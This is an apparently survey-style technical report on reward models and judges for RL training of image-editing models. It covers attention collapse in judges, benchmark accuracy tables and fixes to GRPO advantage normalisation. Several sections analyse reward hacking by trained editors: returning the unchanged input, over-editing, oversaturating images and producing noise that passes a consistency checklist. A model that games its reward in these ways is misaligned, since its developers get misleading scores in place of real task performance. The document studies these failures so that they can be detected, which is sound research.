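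| Cai and colleagues | Instruction following | Attribute and context preservation | Perceptual quality |
| Wu and colleagues | Instruction following | Part of instruction following | Visual quality |

Sources disagree about the last row. The rubric that Wu and colleagues gave EditReward's annotators lists avoiding unprompted changes as one of the criteria for instruction following, and an edit that noticeably altered other areas could drop to 2 points out of 4. Long and colleagues, however, write that the annotations cover only instruction adherence and neglect consistency with the source. The annotators did consider consistency, but as part of the instruction-following score, so an edit that painted half the car and one that painted the whole car but changed the house could both receive a 2. EditReward has no separate consistency score that a developer could inspect or give more weight.

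### Judges that overlook the source image

A judge that receives all three inputs may still make little use of the source image. In February 2026, Long and colleagues reported that judges of edits tend to assess the edited image almost on its own, a failure they call attention collapse. In one of their examples, a judge called EditScore missed that an editor had removed a doctor's mask and changed a patient's pose.

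Their evidence comes from attention weights. A vision-language model cuts each image into patches and, for every word it writes, computes weights that set how much it draws on each patch. Long and colleagues recorded these weights while judge models wrote out their reasoning, averaged them over the network's last five layers, and arranged them on a 24-by-24 grid for each image. They then scaled each grid's 576 cells to add up to 1.

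To summarise a grid, they computed its entropy, $H = -\sum A_{ij} \log A_{ij}$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight in one cell. Entropy is 0 if all the attention falls on one cell and 6.36 if it is spread evenly over all 576. They used 776 edits from EditReward-Bench. *EditScore* (2025) introduced this benchmark, which covers 13 kinds of editing task and 11 editing models. Wu and colleagues gave a different benchmark the same name. The table compares a baseline judge with SpatialReward, which first draws boxes around the edited regions.

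| Measurement | Baseline | SpatialReward |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over the source image | 2.88 | 5.71 |
| Entropy gap between source and edited image | 3.48 | 1.16 |
| Attention held by the top tenth of source cells | 84% | 37% |
| Correlation between source maps of different samples | 0.04 | 0.12 |

An entropy of 2.88 is equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 18 cells, and 5.71 to about 300. So the baseline attended to a few small spots in the source image, while SpatialReward attended to about half of it. Long and colleagues interpret the spots as attention sinks, patches that absorb attention without contributing useful information.

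The numbers do not quite establish that. Each grid sums to 1 on its own, so entropy measures how attention is spread within the source image, not how much the source receives relative to the edited image. A judge that put half its attention on the source would also have low entropy if all of that half fell on the car, which might be sensible for the edit "make the car red".

The baseline's source entropy and its gap add up to 6.36, the maximum, which suggests that its attention to the edited image was almost uniform. This does not look like close inspection of the edit either.

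The correlations are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. If the baseline's attention always sank into the same places, its maps for different samples should be similar, but their correlation was only 0.04. The paper's main text presents SpatialReward's higher correlation as an improvement in stability, but the appendix says low correlation is desirable.

Attention weights show where a layer draws information from, but not whether that information changed the score. Information from the source image could also have reached the judge's reasoning through earlier layers, which the attention maps leave out. A more direct test would be to replace the source image with an unrelated photograph and check whether the consistency score falls.

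Accuracy offers some indirect support. On the consistency questions in EditReward-Bench, EditScore matched human judgments 59% of the time and SpatialReward 67%. GPT-5 also reached 67% with an ordinary VIEScore prompt, so this accuracy does not require drawing boxes.

### Accuracy on each dimension

EditReward-Compass tests whether other judges have trouble with consistency. It contains 2,251 pairs of edits, each kept only if all five annotators agreed on the better one. Many pairs come from a single editor, with randomness added during sampling much as in Flow-GRPO, to resemble reward training.

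| Judge | Execution | Consistency | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning first | 80% | 57% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 25% | 34% |
| EditScore, built on Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% | 52% | 56% |
| EditReward | 55% | none | 64% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average of the 21 reward models tested, but it was much weaker on consistency and visual quality than on execution. Some scores for choosing between two images were as low as 25%, probably because the benchmark counts it as an error when a model scores both images equally, so a score of 45% may not be worse than guessing.

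Letting a model reason before it scored helped with execution and visual quality, but not reliably with consistency. In the benchmark's tests, six models scored edits with and without reasoning first. With reasoning, all six improved on execution, by about 8 percentage points on average, and on visual quality, by about 13, but three improved on consistency and three got worse. Reasoning presumably doesn't help much with consistency if the model hasn't noticed a change in the image, such as altered windows.

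More detailed instructions to the judge had a larger effect on consistency. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on consistency rose from 12% with EditScore's prompt to 26% with the benchmark's own prompt.

A judge can also do better on consistency than on execution. When Cai and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the EditReward-Bench from *EditScore*, it got 76% on consistency and 66% on execution. The two benchmarks differ in their editors, tasks and prompts, so the judge's scores depend partly on the benchmark.

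### Finer comparisons

A judge also has to tell apart edits of similar quality. Long and colleagues built MER-Bench to test this with instructions that combine two to five changes, such as altering an expression and replacing a scarf with a necklace. Annotators sorted edits from 11 systems into good, medium and poor. The benchmark has 200 sets each of two, three and four images. Sets of three have one image from each tier, and sets of four add an image that differs from the others only in subtle ways. The judge scores each image separately, and a set counts as correct only if the scores rank all its images correctly.

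| Judge | Tested by | Two images | Three images | Four images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Long and colleagues | 66% | 29% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | Long and colleagues | 72% | 39% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | Cai and colleagues | 79.5% | 42.5% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cai and colleagues | 79% | 60.5% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Cai and colleagues | 82.5% | 63% | 26% |
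| CheckDistill | Cai and colleagues | 82% | 60.5% | 27.5% |

Much of GPT-5's fall from 72% to 16% comes from the counting rule. A set of three images contains three pairs, and a set of four contains six. A judge that got each pair right 72% of the time, independently, would correctly order $0.72^3 = 37\%$ of the three-image sets and $0.72^6 = 14\%$ of the four-image sets. GPT-5 did slightly better than that. However, the pairs are not independent, because scores cannot put A above B, B above C and C above A. The expected figures should therefore be somewhat higher, and part of the fall may be a real decline in accuracy.

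GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each correctly ordered about 40% as many four-image sets as three-image sets. If three of the images were about as hard to order in both kinds of set, the judges placed the fourth correctly about 40% of the time when they had ordered the other three correctly. Chance would give 25%. So the judges can usually tell a good edit from a poor one, but they do only moderately better than chance on finer distinctions.

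Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on their own benchmark, where GPT-5 scored 58%, 39% and 13% on sets of two, three and four. Random guessing scored 26%, 11% and 1%, so the ratio of GPT-5's score to guessing rose as its accuracy fell.

Judges had improved by October 2026, when Cai and colleagues published their results. The best four-image score was 29%, from a nine-billion-parameter model they had trained with GRPO as a comparison for CheckDistill. But GPT-4.1 scored 66% on pairs in one paper and 79.5% in the other, so part of the apparent progress comes from the test procedure.

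The kind of edit also matters. GPT-5 correctly ranked 52% of the sets about general changes, such as objects and backgrounds, but 30% of those about fine human details, such as skin texture and slight changes in expression. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 46% on both, so fine human details are not harder for every judge.

### Using a text-to-image reward for edits

Editing judges are still unreliable and expensive to build, so one alternative is to reuse text-to-image reward models. But these models need a complete description of a picture, and an editing instruction describes only a change. If the instruction is "make the car red", any picture of a red car would score well, because the instruction doesn't mention the brick house, street or number plate in the original image.

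Ma and colleagues propose a fix in Lever-Edit, published in August 2026. A vision-language model looks at the source image and the instruction and describes what the edited image should show, such as "a red car parked outside a brick house". The text-to-image reward model then scores the edit against this description. Matching the changed part of the description counts as execution, and matching the rest counts as consistency.

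Even an accurate description may work poorly with a particular reward model, so Lever-Edit adapts the describer. Ma and colleagues keep the vision-language model fixed and train a short string of numerical inputs placed before its prompt. They use reinforcement learning to favour descriptions that score well with two text-to-image rewards, HPSv3 and RealGen. Because this training could teach the describer to write whatever raises the score, they also train it to imitate descriptions from a stronger model. They then freeze the describer and train the editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, on the text-to-image rewards alone.

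The descriptions made HPSv3 a better judge. With them, it beat EditScore by about 9 percentage points on execution on preference pairs from EditReward-Bench. Its accuracy on consistency dropped sharply when it used the raw instruction instead.

The results for the trained editors are less clear. The execution and consistency scores in this table come from EditScore. GEdit is a separate editing benchmark scored out of 10.

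| Editor | HPSv3 | Execution | Consistency | GEdit overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 5.27 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 5.763 |
| Trained with raw instructions | 5.98 | 0.731 | 0.904 | 5.755 |
| Trained with descriptions from a strong closed model | 8.26 | 0.719 | 0.925 | 5.517 |
| Trained with Lever-Edit | 14.98 | 0.704 | 0.926 | 5.788 |

Lever-Edit improved both execution and consistency over the base model. However, raw instructions produced better execution and also improved consistency, despite the mismatch. HPSv3, one of the training rewards, rose by almost 10 points, while the score on GEdit, a separate benchmark, rose by only 0.025. This difference is a reason to suspect reward hacking, though the higher consistency score is evidence against a simple collapse.

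Some of the gain in HPSv3 may come from the text instead of the pictures. Ma and colleagues also report that SigLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text, rose from 0.0769 for the base model to 0.0788 for Lever-Edit. But the base model's pictures already scored 0.0784 when paired with Lever-Edit's descriptions, so about four-fifths of the increase came from changing the text. The comparison also includes no editor trained on an editing reward, so it cannot show whether Lever-Edit is a good substitute for one.

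Ma and colleagues acknowledge that text "cannot fully encode low-level identity or pixel-accurate preservation". "A brick house" fits the house in the photograph and thousands of others. A longer description could mention the number of windows and the colour of the door, but not the exact position of every brick or the features that make a face recognisable. An editor trained this way can therefore replace the house with a similar one and lose little or no reward.

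## How editing models raise their scores by changing too little or too much

An editing model can earn a high score for a bad edit by changing too little or too much. If asked to repaint a car in a photograph, it can return the image almost unchanged and score well for consistency, or it can repaint the car but also alter the house, the street and the sky. Researchers have observed both, and a reward that discourages one can encourage the other.

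### Copying the source image

The best-documented case of copying is the editor that Zhao and colleagues trained, which gradually began returning its input. They started from Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, an openly available editor, and trained it for only 150 steps. Their reward model gave each edit one mark from 1 to 5 for execution and another for consistency. They rescaled both marks to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them:

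$$R = 0.5 \times \text{Execution} + 0.5 \times \text{Consistency}$$

An untouched copy has an execution score of 0 and a consistency score of 1, for a reward of 0.50. A weak attempt that repaints part of the car and disturbs some of the background might score 0.3 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.45. If both appear in the same group, training favours the copy. A copy gets a higher reward than any edit whose two scores add up to less than 1.

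This arithmetic assumes that the lowest mark becomes 0, but Zhao and colleagues say only that they normalised the marks to between 0 and 1. They trained with the Edit-R1 framework. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *UniWorld-V2*, subtract the lowest possible mark and divide by the range, so a 1 becomes a 0. If Zhao and colleagues divided by 5 instead, a copy would score 0.2 for execution and 0.60 overall, which is still higher than the 0.50 for an attempt with marks of 2 and 3.

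The next table gives their measured results for three reward formulas. GEdit uses VIEScore's two scores, so its "semantic consistency" score again covers both execution and over-editing.

| Reward formula | GEdit semantic consistency | GEdit perceptual quality | GEdit overall | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
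| 0.6 × execution + 0.4 × consistency | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| Execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

With equal weights, the editor almost stopped editing. Its perceptual quality was still the highest in the table, because an unedited photograph usually looks natural. A developer who tracked only visual quality would have seen a clear improvement. ImgEdit's scoring also penalized the lack of editing fairly lightly. The copying editor scored 2.17 on ImgEdit, higher than the 1.88 for InstructPix2Pix, an editor from 2022 that does attempt the edits. On GEdit, the order was reversed, with 1.06 for the copying editor and 3.68 for InstructPix2Pix.

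The arithmetic shows how a copy can get the highest score in a group, but it doesn't explain why a good editing model would start copying. The base model's edits mostly succeeded, so they probably earned well above 0.50, and replacing them with copies would have lowered the average reward. It seems more likely that the model shifted towards copying gradually. When every edit in a group repaints the car properly, the execution scores are equal and only the consistency scores differ, so training favours the edit that changed the least. Over many groups, this could weaken the edits until some fail. Once most of the edits in a group fail, a copy scores highest.

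Editors may also have learned to copy the input before reward training. Li and colleagues write that imitation training can teach editors to ignore complex instructions and reconstruct the input, and reward training could then reinforce this behavior.

The copying editor, trained with equal weights on consistency and execution, may have exploited the consistency score without ending up with a higher total reward than the base model. Zhao and colleagues plotted the two scores separately, and they describe this editor as over-optimising consistency while neglecting execution. But they also report that the total reward rose steadily only under the last formula in the table.

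Raising the weight on execution to 0.6 only partly helped. The weak attempt now scores slightly higher than a copy, 0.42 to 0.40. The paper gives two accounts of what went wrong this time. According to the main text, the new weights reduced copying slightly but didn't prevent it. According to the appendix, execution improved but consistency with the source got worse. The fall in semantic consistency from 8.15 to 6.78 fits either account, because that score covers both failures.

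### Making consistency depend on execution

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the weighted average with the same kind of product that they used against the black silhouettes:

$$R = \text{Execution} \times (0.6 + 0.4 \times \text{Consistency})$$

The table compares the three formulas on five invented edits.

| Edit | Execution | Consistency | Equal weights | 0.6 / 0.4 weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
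| Untouched copy | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Weak attempt | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.252 |
| Careful but incomplete edit | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.528 |
| Full execution, nothing preserved | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Perfect edit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The product strongly discourages copying, since even the weak attempt now scores higher than the copy. But it is the only one of the three formulas that ranks the edit that preserved nothing above the careful edit, by 0.60 to 0.528. This comparison was calculated from the formulas and is not a result that Zhao and colleagues report.

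Such a case could arise under their marking scheme if the instruction were "make the car red and remove the number plate". An edit that repaints the car, leaves the plate on and preserves everything else would probably get 3 out of 5 for execution, because one requested element is missing. Its reward would be 0.50. A picture of a different red car without a plate, on a different street, could get full marks for execution, because the judge is supposed to ignore unrequested changes when marking it. Even with the lowest mark for consistency, this picture would get a reward of 0.60.

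An editor that receives the source image will seldom replace the whole scene, so smaller trade-offs between execution and consistency probably matter more. An edit with execution 0.9 and consistency 1 gets a reward of 0.90. If the editor paints the car more thoroughly but also changes a few windows, the scores might become 1 and 0.8, raising the reward to 0.92. With equal weights, the same change would have lowered the reward from 0.95 to 0.90. Near a perfect edit, the product gives execution two and a half times as much weight as consistency.

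There is little sign that the trained editor made many such trades. Widespread over-editing should have lowered its semantic consistency, but it scored 8.25, slightly above the base model's 8.15. However, the editor was trained with the formula for only 150 steps, and a longer run might have led to more of these trades.

Most of the improvement on GEdit came from perceptual quality, which rose by 0.34, compared with 0.10 for semantic consistency, even though the reward did not measure visual quality. When Zhao and colleagues used two general vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, as judges, perceptual quality also rose, to 8.22 and 8.16, while semantic consistency fell to 8.04 and 7.94. One possible reason is that the editors stayed a little closer to the source photographs. The copying editor had the best perceptual quality of all, so keeping slightly more of the source could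 raise this score too. Measuring how much each editor changes a picture would help test this explanation.

The marking scheme also lets an editor make every photograph a little more colourful without losing any reward, and no formula can close this gap. When the judge marks consistency, it is supposed to ignore small differences in sharpness, contrast, lighting, colour temperature and saturation, unless the instruction mentions them. When it marks execution, it is supposed to ignore realism and rendering quality. These exceptions are sensible, because an edit such as repainting a car can slightly change the light around it.

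### Over-editing under EditReward

Long and colleagues observed the opposite failure in OmniGen2, another openly available editor. They trained one version with EditReward, a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on human ratings, and another with their own reward model, SpatialReward. They then used GPT-4.1 to score both versions on GEdit and ImgEdit.

| Reward in training | GEdit semantic consistency | GEdit perceptual quality | GEdit overall | ImgEdit |
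|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.88 | 7.38 | 6.42 | 3.44 |
| EditReward | 7.43 | 7.89 | 7.19 | 3.63 |
| SpatialReward | 7.64 | 8.01 | 7.32 | 3.72 |

Every score rose under EditReward, but Long and colleagues report severe content drift, in which the trained editor altered parts of the picture that the instruction had not mentioned. Their evidence is a set of side-by-side examples that they chose themselves, with instructions such as turning a goat yellow or making a bird flap its wings. They did not measure how often the drift occurred or how large it was.

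The benchmark does not confirm the drift, since the semantic consistency score went up. The examples may be unrepresentative, better execution may have outweighed the drift, or GPT-4.1 may have failed to detect it. The last explanation is plausible, because GPT-4.1 did poorly on consistency in EditReward-Compass.

Long and colleagues blame the drift on EditReward's human ratings, although the annotators gave lower scores to edits that made unrequested changes. Wu and colleagues included the same rule in the reward model's prompt, giving the example that replacing one object should not change the background or lighting.

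But Wu and colleagues also confirm the flaw. When they analyzed EditReward's errors, they found that it sometimes gave high scores to edits with substantially altered backgrounds, "despite our explicit training" on this criterion. One such edit changed the requested object successfully but badly distorted everything behind it, and it received around 3.5 out of 4. The reward model did not learn to apply the rule reliably, so the account of the drift may well be right even though the explanation for it is wrong.

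Part of the reason may be how EditReward combines its scores. It predicts one score for instruction following and one for visual quality, and its final version averages them. If the predictions matched the annotators' marking scheme exactly, a faithful edit with a minor visual flaw would get 4 for instruction following and 3 for visual quality, while an edit that slightly altered the background but looked flawless would get 3 and 4. Both average 3.5, so any bias toward attractive pictures would put the second edit ahead.

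Wu and colleagues found that EditReward tends to overrate bright images and saturated colours. In one example, human experts rated a picture 2.0 because it was oversaturated and implausible, but EditReward gave it around 3.8. Wu and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the vision-language model they started from. Their prompt may add to it, since it asks for colours and atmosphere that "enhance the image". An editor trained on this reward could therefore raise its score by brightening the whole scene, even when the instruction concerns only the car.

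The annotators' attention may matter as well. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* that when people glance at an edit, unrequested changes are often what they notice least. If the changed picture looks plausible, many raters will not compare the windows of the house one by one. Wu and colleagues had only one annotator rate each image in the training data. They checked random samples during the work, but no second person routinely checked every rating for such mistakes.

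SpatialReward, which scores consistency separately, did better on both benchmarks and in the examples that Long and colleagues show. But they still noticed reward hacking late in the editor's 1,000-step training run with SpatialReward, and went back to the version saved at step 800.

Their formula also gives a substantial reward for copying. It raises a weighted sum of execution and consistency to the power 0.8 and multiplies it by visual quality to the power 0.2. An untouched copy with perfect visual quality would earn about 0.48 of the maximum if consistency has a weight of 0.4, as in the main text, or 0.66 if the weight is 0.6, as in the appendix. Yet Long and colleagues report no collapse into copying, and semantic consistency rose to 7.64, so a formula that rewards copies does not always produce an editor that makes them. Their run used a different editor and algorithm from the run by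 Zhao and colleagues, and it penalized moving too far from the base model. Any of these could explain the different outcome.

### Rewarding one side at a time

Chen and colleagues, who are not the *ReasonEdit* team, tested the two kinds of reward separately. They trained FLUX.1 Kontext with a method called ARRO, in which a vision-language model compares the source image with the edit and identifies missing requested changes and any unrequested changes. Each mistake lowers the reward by one point. They then trained versions that used only one of the two mistake counts, with the same data and settings, and measured the results with EditScore on four benchmarks.

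| Reward in training | Average EditScore, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.21 |
| Missing changes only | 4.09 |
| Unrequested changes only | about 0 |
| Both counts, added together first | 4.35 |
| Both counts, compared within the group separately | 5.88 |

When the reward penalized only missing changes, the editor became worse than it was before training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to over-editing, since the reward did not penalize changes to the rest of the picture. The result is what one would expect from such a reward, but the table alone is not enough to confirm the explanation, because the overall score also drops when pictures look worse.

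In the second one-sided run, the reward only penalised unrequested changes, and by about step 170 the editor was producing high-frequency noise. This is more surprising than the first run's result, because such a reward should lead to copying, which leaves the photograph without any unrequested changes. The judge's scores indicated almost no unrequested changes in the noisy pictures, although a person would say that everything had changed.

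The way ARRO counts mistakes may explain this. The judge first describes the problems in each edit, and a language model merges the descriptions from the whole group into one checklist. The judge then marks which items are visible in each picture, without adding new ones. If an item is "the house has an extra window", the judge would not mark it for a picture of pure noise. Noise could therefore pass a checklist that a recognisable but slightly altered photograph would fail. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the outcome shows that an editor can satisfy a consistency reward without preserving anything.

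When Chen and colleagues added the two counts together before comparing the edits in a group, the average fell to 4.35, below the base model's. It rose to 5.88 only when they compared the edits on each count separately and then combined the results. They attribute the difference to the more variable count dominating the sum.

As another comparison, they kept this separate treatment but replaced the two counts with EditScore's own ratings for execution and consistency. The resulting editor averaged only 3.78, even though EditScore was also the evaluator. They also measured how much each editor changed the pixels outside the object it was supposed to edit:

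| Editor | Average EditScore | Change outside the target, relative to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.21 | |
| Trained on EditScore's execution and consistency ratings | 3.78 | −6.8% |
| Trained with ARRO | 5.88 | −8.4% |

The editor trained on EditScore's ratings preserved the surroundings almost as well as ARRO's editor did, but scored far lower overall. It may have followed fewer instructions, or its pictures may have looked worse, since neither of its two rewards covered visual quality. An edit can therefore change little outside the target and still be poor. The pixel measure also depends on how accurately a separate program outlines the target, and it counts a slight shift of the whole picture as change everywhere.

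Ten evaluators compared edits by ARRO and the EditScore-trained editor on 60 examples, without knowing which editor had made which. They preferred ARRO's edits in 61% of the 600 judgements and the other editor's in 23%, and called the rest ties. This supports the ranking of these two editors, though 60 examples is a small sample.

Chen and colleagues tested EditScore's consistency rating on simple computer-generated scenes, using edits that recoloured between 5 and 50 objects exactly as requested and changed nothing else. The rating should have been the same each time, but it varied. ARRO's judge correctly found no unrequested changes in any of the scenes. If a consistency rating falls when an editor makes many requested changes, it rewards the editor for making fewer of them.

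A benchmark can have the same flaw as a one-sided reward. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026) argues this for medical image editing along a clinical scale, such as disease severity. If the benchmark measures only whether the target feature changed, an editor can score well by also changing features that tend to accompany it. For instance, an edit meant to show a more advanced disease might also make the patient look older. The paper calls this reward hacking, although the misleading score is part of the evaluation and need not have been used in training.

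### Drift under smaller judges

The judge's ability also affects how far an editor strays from the source image. Li and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-Edit for the same number of steps with general vision-language models of different sizes as judges. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the edits visibly departed from the source. The problem was milder with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and the largest judge, with 32 billion, gave the best benchmark results. The evidence for the drift is again sample pictures.

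Zhao and colleagues found that, in a newer family of models, a larger judge was no better at noticing unwanted changes. They compared judges' consistency scores with those of human experts on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen3-VL-8B was off by 1.12 points on average, and Qwen3-VL-32B by 1.14. The editor trained with the larger judge scored 4.28 on ImgEdit, compared with 4.36 for the one trained with the smaller judge and 4.35 for the base model. Zhao and colleagues observed that both judges often missed small changes and gave scores that were too high. Their own 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained specifically to score edits, was off by 0.73 points.

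The same judge can also lead to very different results. Li and colleagues used their 32-billion-parameter judge to raise Qwen-Image-Edit's GEdit score from 7.54 to 7.76. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same editor with this kind of judge and scoring method, its score fell to 4.06. They blame noisy scores, but noise in the judge cannot fully explain the difference. The teams used different training images and instructions, and Li and colleagues also discarded groups in which all the edits had nearly the same high score.

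## How training magnifies small scoring errors

A reward model can misjudge an image by a tiny amount and still change the image model a great deal. This is possible because of a step in GRPO that the red-car example left out. After subtracting the group's average from each score, the standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average. For a group of $G$ images with average score $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $s$, the advantage of image $i$, whose own score is $r_i$, is

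$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Dividing by the spread puts scores from different reward models on the same scale, so developers don't have to readjust the size of the updates for each model. HPS, for example, gives typical pictures scores below 0.3, while UnifiedReward gives them around 3. But the division also discards all information about how large the differences between scores were.

### Why the size of a difference disappears

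Suppose one group of four pictures gets nearly identical scores and another gets very different ones:

| Picture | Score in narrow group | Score in wide group | Advantage in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3290 | 0.2 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.3292 | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.3294 | 0.6 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.3296 | 0.8 | +1.34 |

In the narrow group, picture D scores 0.0003 above the average and the standard deviation is about 0.00022, so dividing the first by the second gives 1.34. In the wide group, D scores 0.3 above the average and the standard deviation is about 0.22, which also gives 1.34. The trivial difference in the narrow group therefore affects training as much as the real difference in the wide group.

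Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for much of the reward hacking in GRPO. They point out that the update divides by the standard deviation, which greatly magnifies small differences. But the differences in a group with a narrow range of scores are small to begin with, so the two effects cancel. The narrow group produces an update the same size as a wide group's, and no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65. The harm comes from making a full-sized update based on a group that may contain nothing worth learning.

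The harm depends on the kind of error. Suppose four edits all repaint the car equally well, so that only the reward model's mistakes separate their scores. Random mistakes favour different features in different groups and largely cancel out over a long run. But if the reward model scores saturated colour slightly too high, the most saturated edit will tend to rank first every time and get a full-sized advantage. Groups of equally good edits should become more common as the policy improves, because fewer of its edits fail outright.

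Scores in real groups can be very close together. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 50 images for each of three prompts and scored them with four reward models. The standard deviation was between 0.007 and 0.01 for HPS, and between 0.0005 and 0.0009 for HP, a newer preference reward whose scores averaged 0.78. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.0005 multiplies every difference between scores by 2,000.

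However, score differences can be meaningful even when the spread is small. In the same paper, HP predicted human choices correctly 88% of the time, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP, whose scores were spread much more widely. The units of a score are arbitrary, so the size of the differences should be judged against that reward model's own errors. A group is suspicious when its scores are much closer together than usual for that reward model.

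Editing probably produces many such groups. *Think Before You Score* (2026) notes that two edits may both follow the instruction and get similarly high scores, even though one looks less realistic or blends less well into the scene. Skipping these groups, as Li and colleagues did, keeps the model from learning from noise but also discards any real difference in realism that the scores failed to reflect.

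### Replacing scores with win rates

Wang and colleagues proposed a different solution in August 2025 and revised their paper in 2026. Their method, Pref-GRPO, has a judge compare every pair of images in a group and choose the better one. Each image's reward is its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of comparisons image } i \text{ wins}}{G - 1}$$

An image that beats five of the seven others in its group gets its win rate, 0.71, as its reward. The win rates then go through the same advantage formula as ordinary scores.

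The researchers used Pref-GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with groups of eight images and a judge called UnifiedReward-Think. For comparison, they trained the same model with Flow-GRPO on scores from HPS, from HPS and CLIP together, and from UnifiedReward. Pref-GRPO had the best overall score on all three benchmarks. On UniGenBench it scored 69.5, compared with 63.6 for UnifiedReward and 61.8 for HPS and CLIP together. It also scored 47 for rendering text and 44 for logical reasoning, compared with 34 and 32 for the UnifiedReward run. Its sample images did not show the saturation and darkening seen in the other runs.

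The arithmetic does not support one part of Wang and colleagues' explanation, that win rates stop the division from magnifying tiny gaps because they spread the rewards between 0 and 1. If a judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.37, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as before. The formula divides out the wider spread just as it did the narrow one, so a consistent ranking of four almost identical images would still produce a full-sized update.

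In a more informative experiment, the researchers kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates. An image won a comparison if its score was higher.

| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
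| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Converting the scores accounts for only about an eighth of Pref-GRPO's lead over the UnifiedReward run on UniGenBench, and about a quarter on GenEval. The rest came from changing the judge to UnifiedReward-Think. That judge compares images, but it also reasons in writing before it decides, so the table does not show that comparing images is better than scoring them one by one.

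The conversion may still have helped with style. Wang and colleagues report that it substantially reduced the darkening, although their evidence is a set of sample images. This may be because win rates limit the influence of outliers. If a picture that exploits the reward model scores far above seven others with similar scores, its advantage under the ordinary formula is close to 2.65. With win rates from a consistent ranking, the top picture gets 1.53, however large its lead.

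More reliable comparisons probably explain most of the rest of the gain. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) tested this more directly by training one model on win rates from a judge that saw each pair of images in a single order, and another on win rates corrected for order by swapping the images. In the single-order version, the image shown first won 62.5% of about 717,000 comparisons. As a result, the first image sampled in each group had an average win rate of 0.625 and the last had 0.376, regardless of what they showed. The single-order model finished 3.84 points behind the swapped-order model. Both used win rates, so the wider spread cannot explain the gap. The paper says position bias is consistent with this result but not proven to be the cause.

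This bias could affect Pref-GRPO too. Wang and colleagues made 112 requests to the judge per step for four groups of eight, or 28 per group. A group of eight contains 28 pairs, so the judge apparently received each pair in only one order. In their test, randomly flipping 10% of the outcomes lowered the UniGenBench score only from 69.5 to 67.9. But random flips do not favour any particular kind of picture, whereas a judge biased towards saturated colour would make the same mistake in group after group.

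Comparing every pair of images is also slow, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size, from 28 for eight images to 120 for sixteen. Wang and colleagues measured 7 seconds of judging per training step for groups of eight, compared with 3 seconds for individual scores. For groups of sixteen, the times were 22 and 5 seconds. They ran the judge on four separate high-end GPUs, so a team with less hardware would wait longer. Checking each pair in both orders would double the number of requests.

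### Giving large differences more weight

A fix that takes less compute is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. *GARDO* (2025) reports that this alone helps reduce reward hacking, and criticizes Pref-GRPO for requiring a lot of compute and working only with preference-based reward models. Without the division, the top picture would get an advantage of 0.0003 in the narrow group above and 0.3 in the wide group, so the narrow group would have a thousandth of the wide group's influence.

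In May 2026, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, went a step further. They also remove the group's standard deviation, then raise each difference from the average to a power greater than one:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \text{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \Delta r_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is again the group's average score. The sign keeps the values for below-average pictures negative, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method favours large differences. With $\gamma = 1$, the top picture in the wide group gets 0.09 and the top picture in the narrow group gets 0.00000009, a ratio of a million to one. The method normalises by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which contains many groups, to keep updates at a workable size without making every group equally important.

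Sun and colleagues derive the rule by finding the small change to the policy that raises the expected reward most for a given penalty. With the usual penalty, the best change to the probability of each image is proportional to its advantage. They then reduce the penalty for images with larger advantages, which introduces the power into the solution. The derivation gives a consistent way to favour large differences, but it assumes, rather than shows, that they are more trustworthy.

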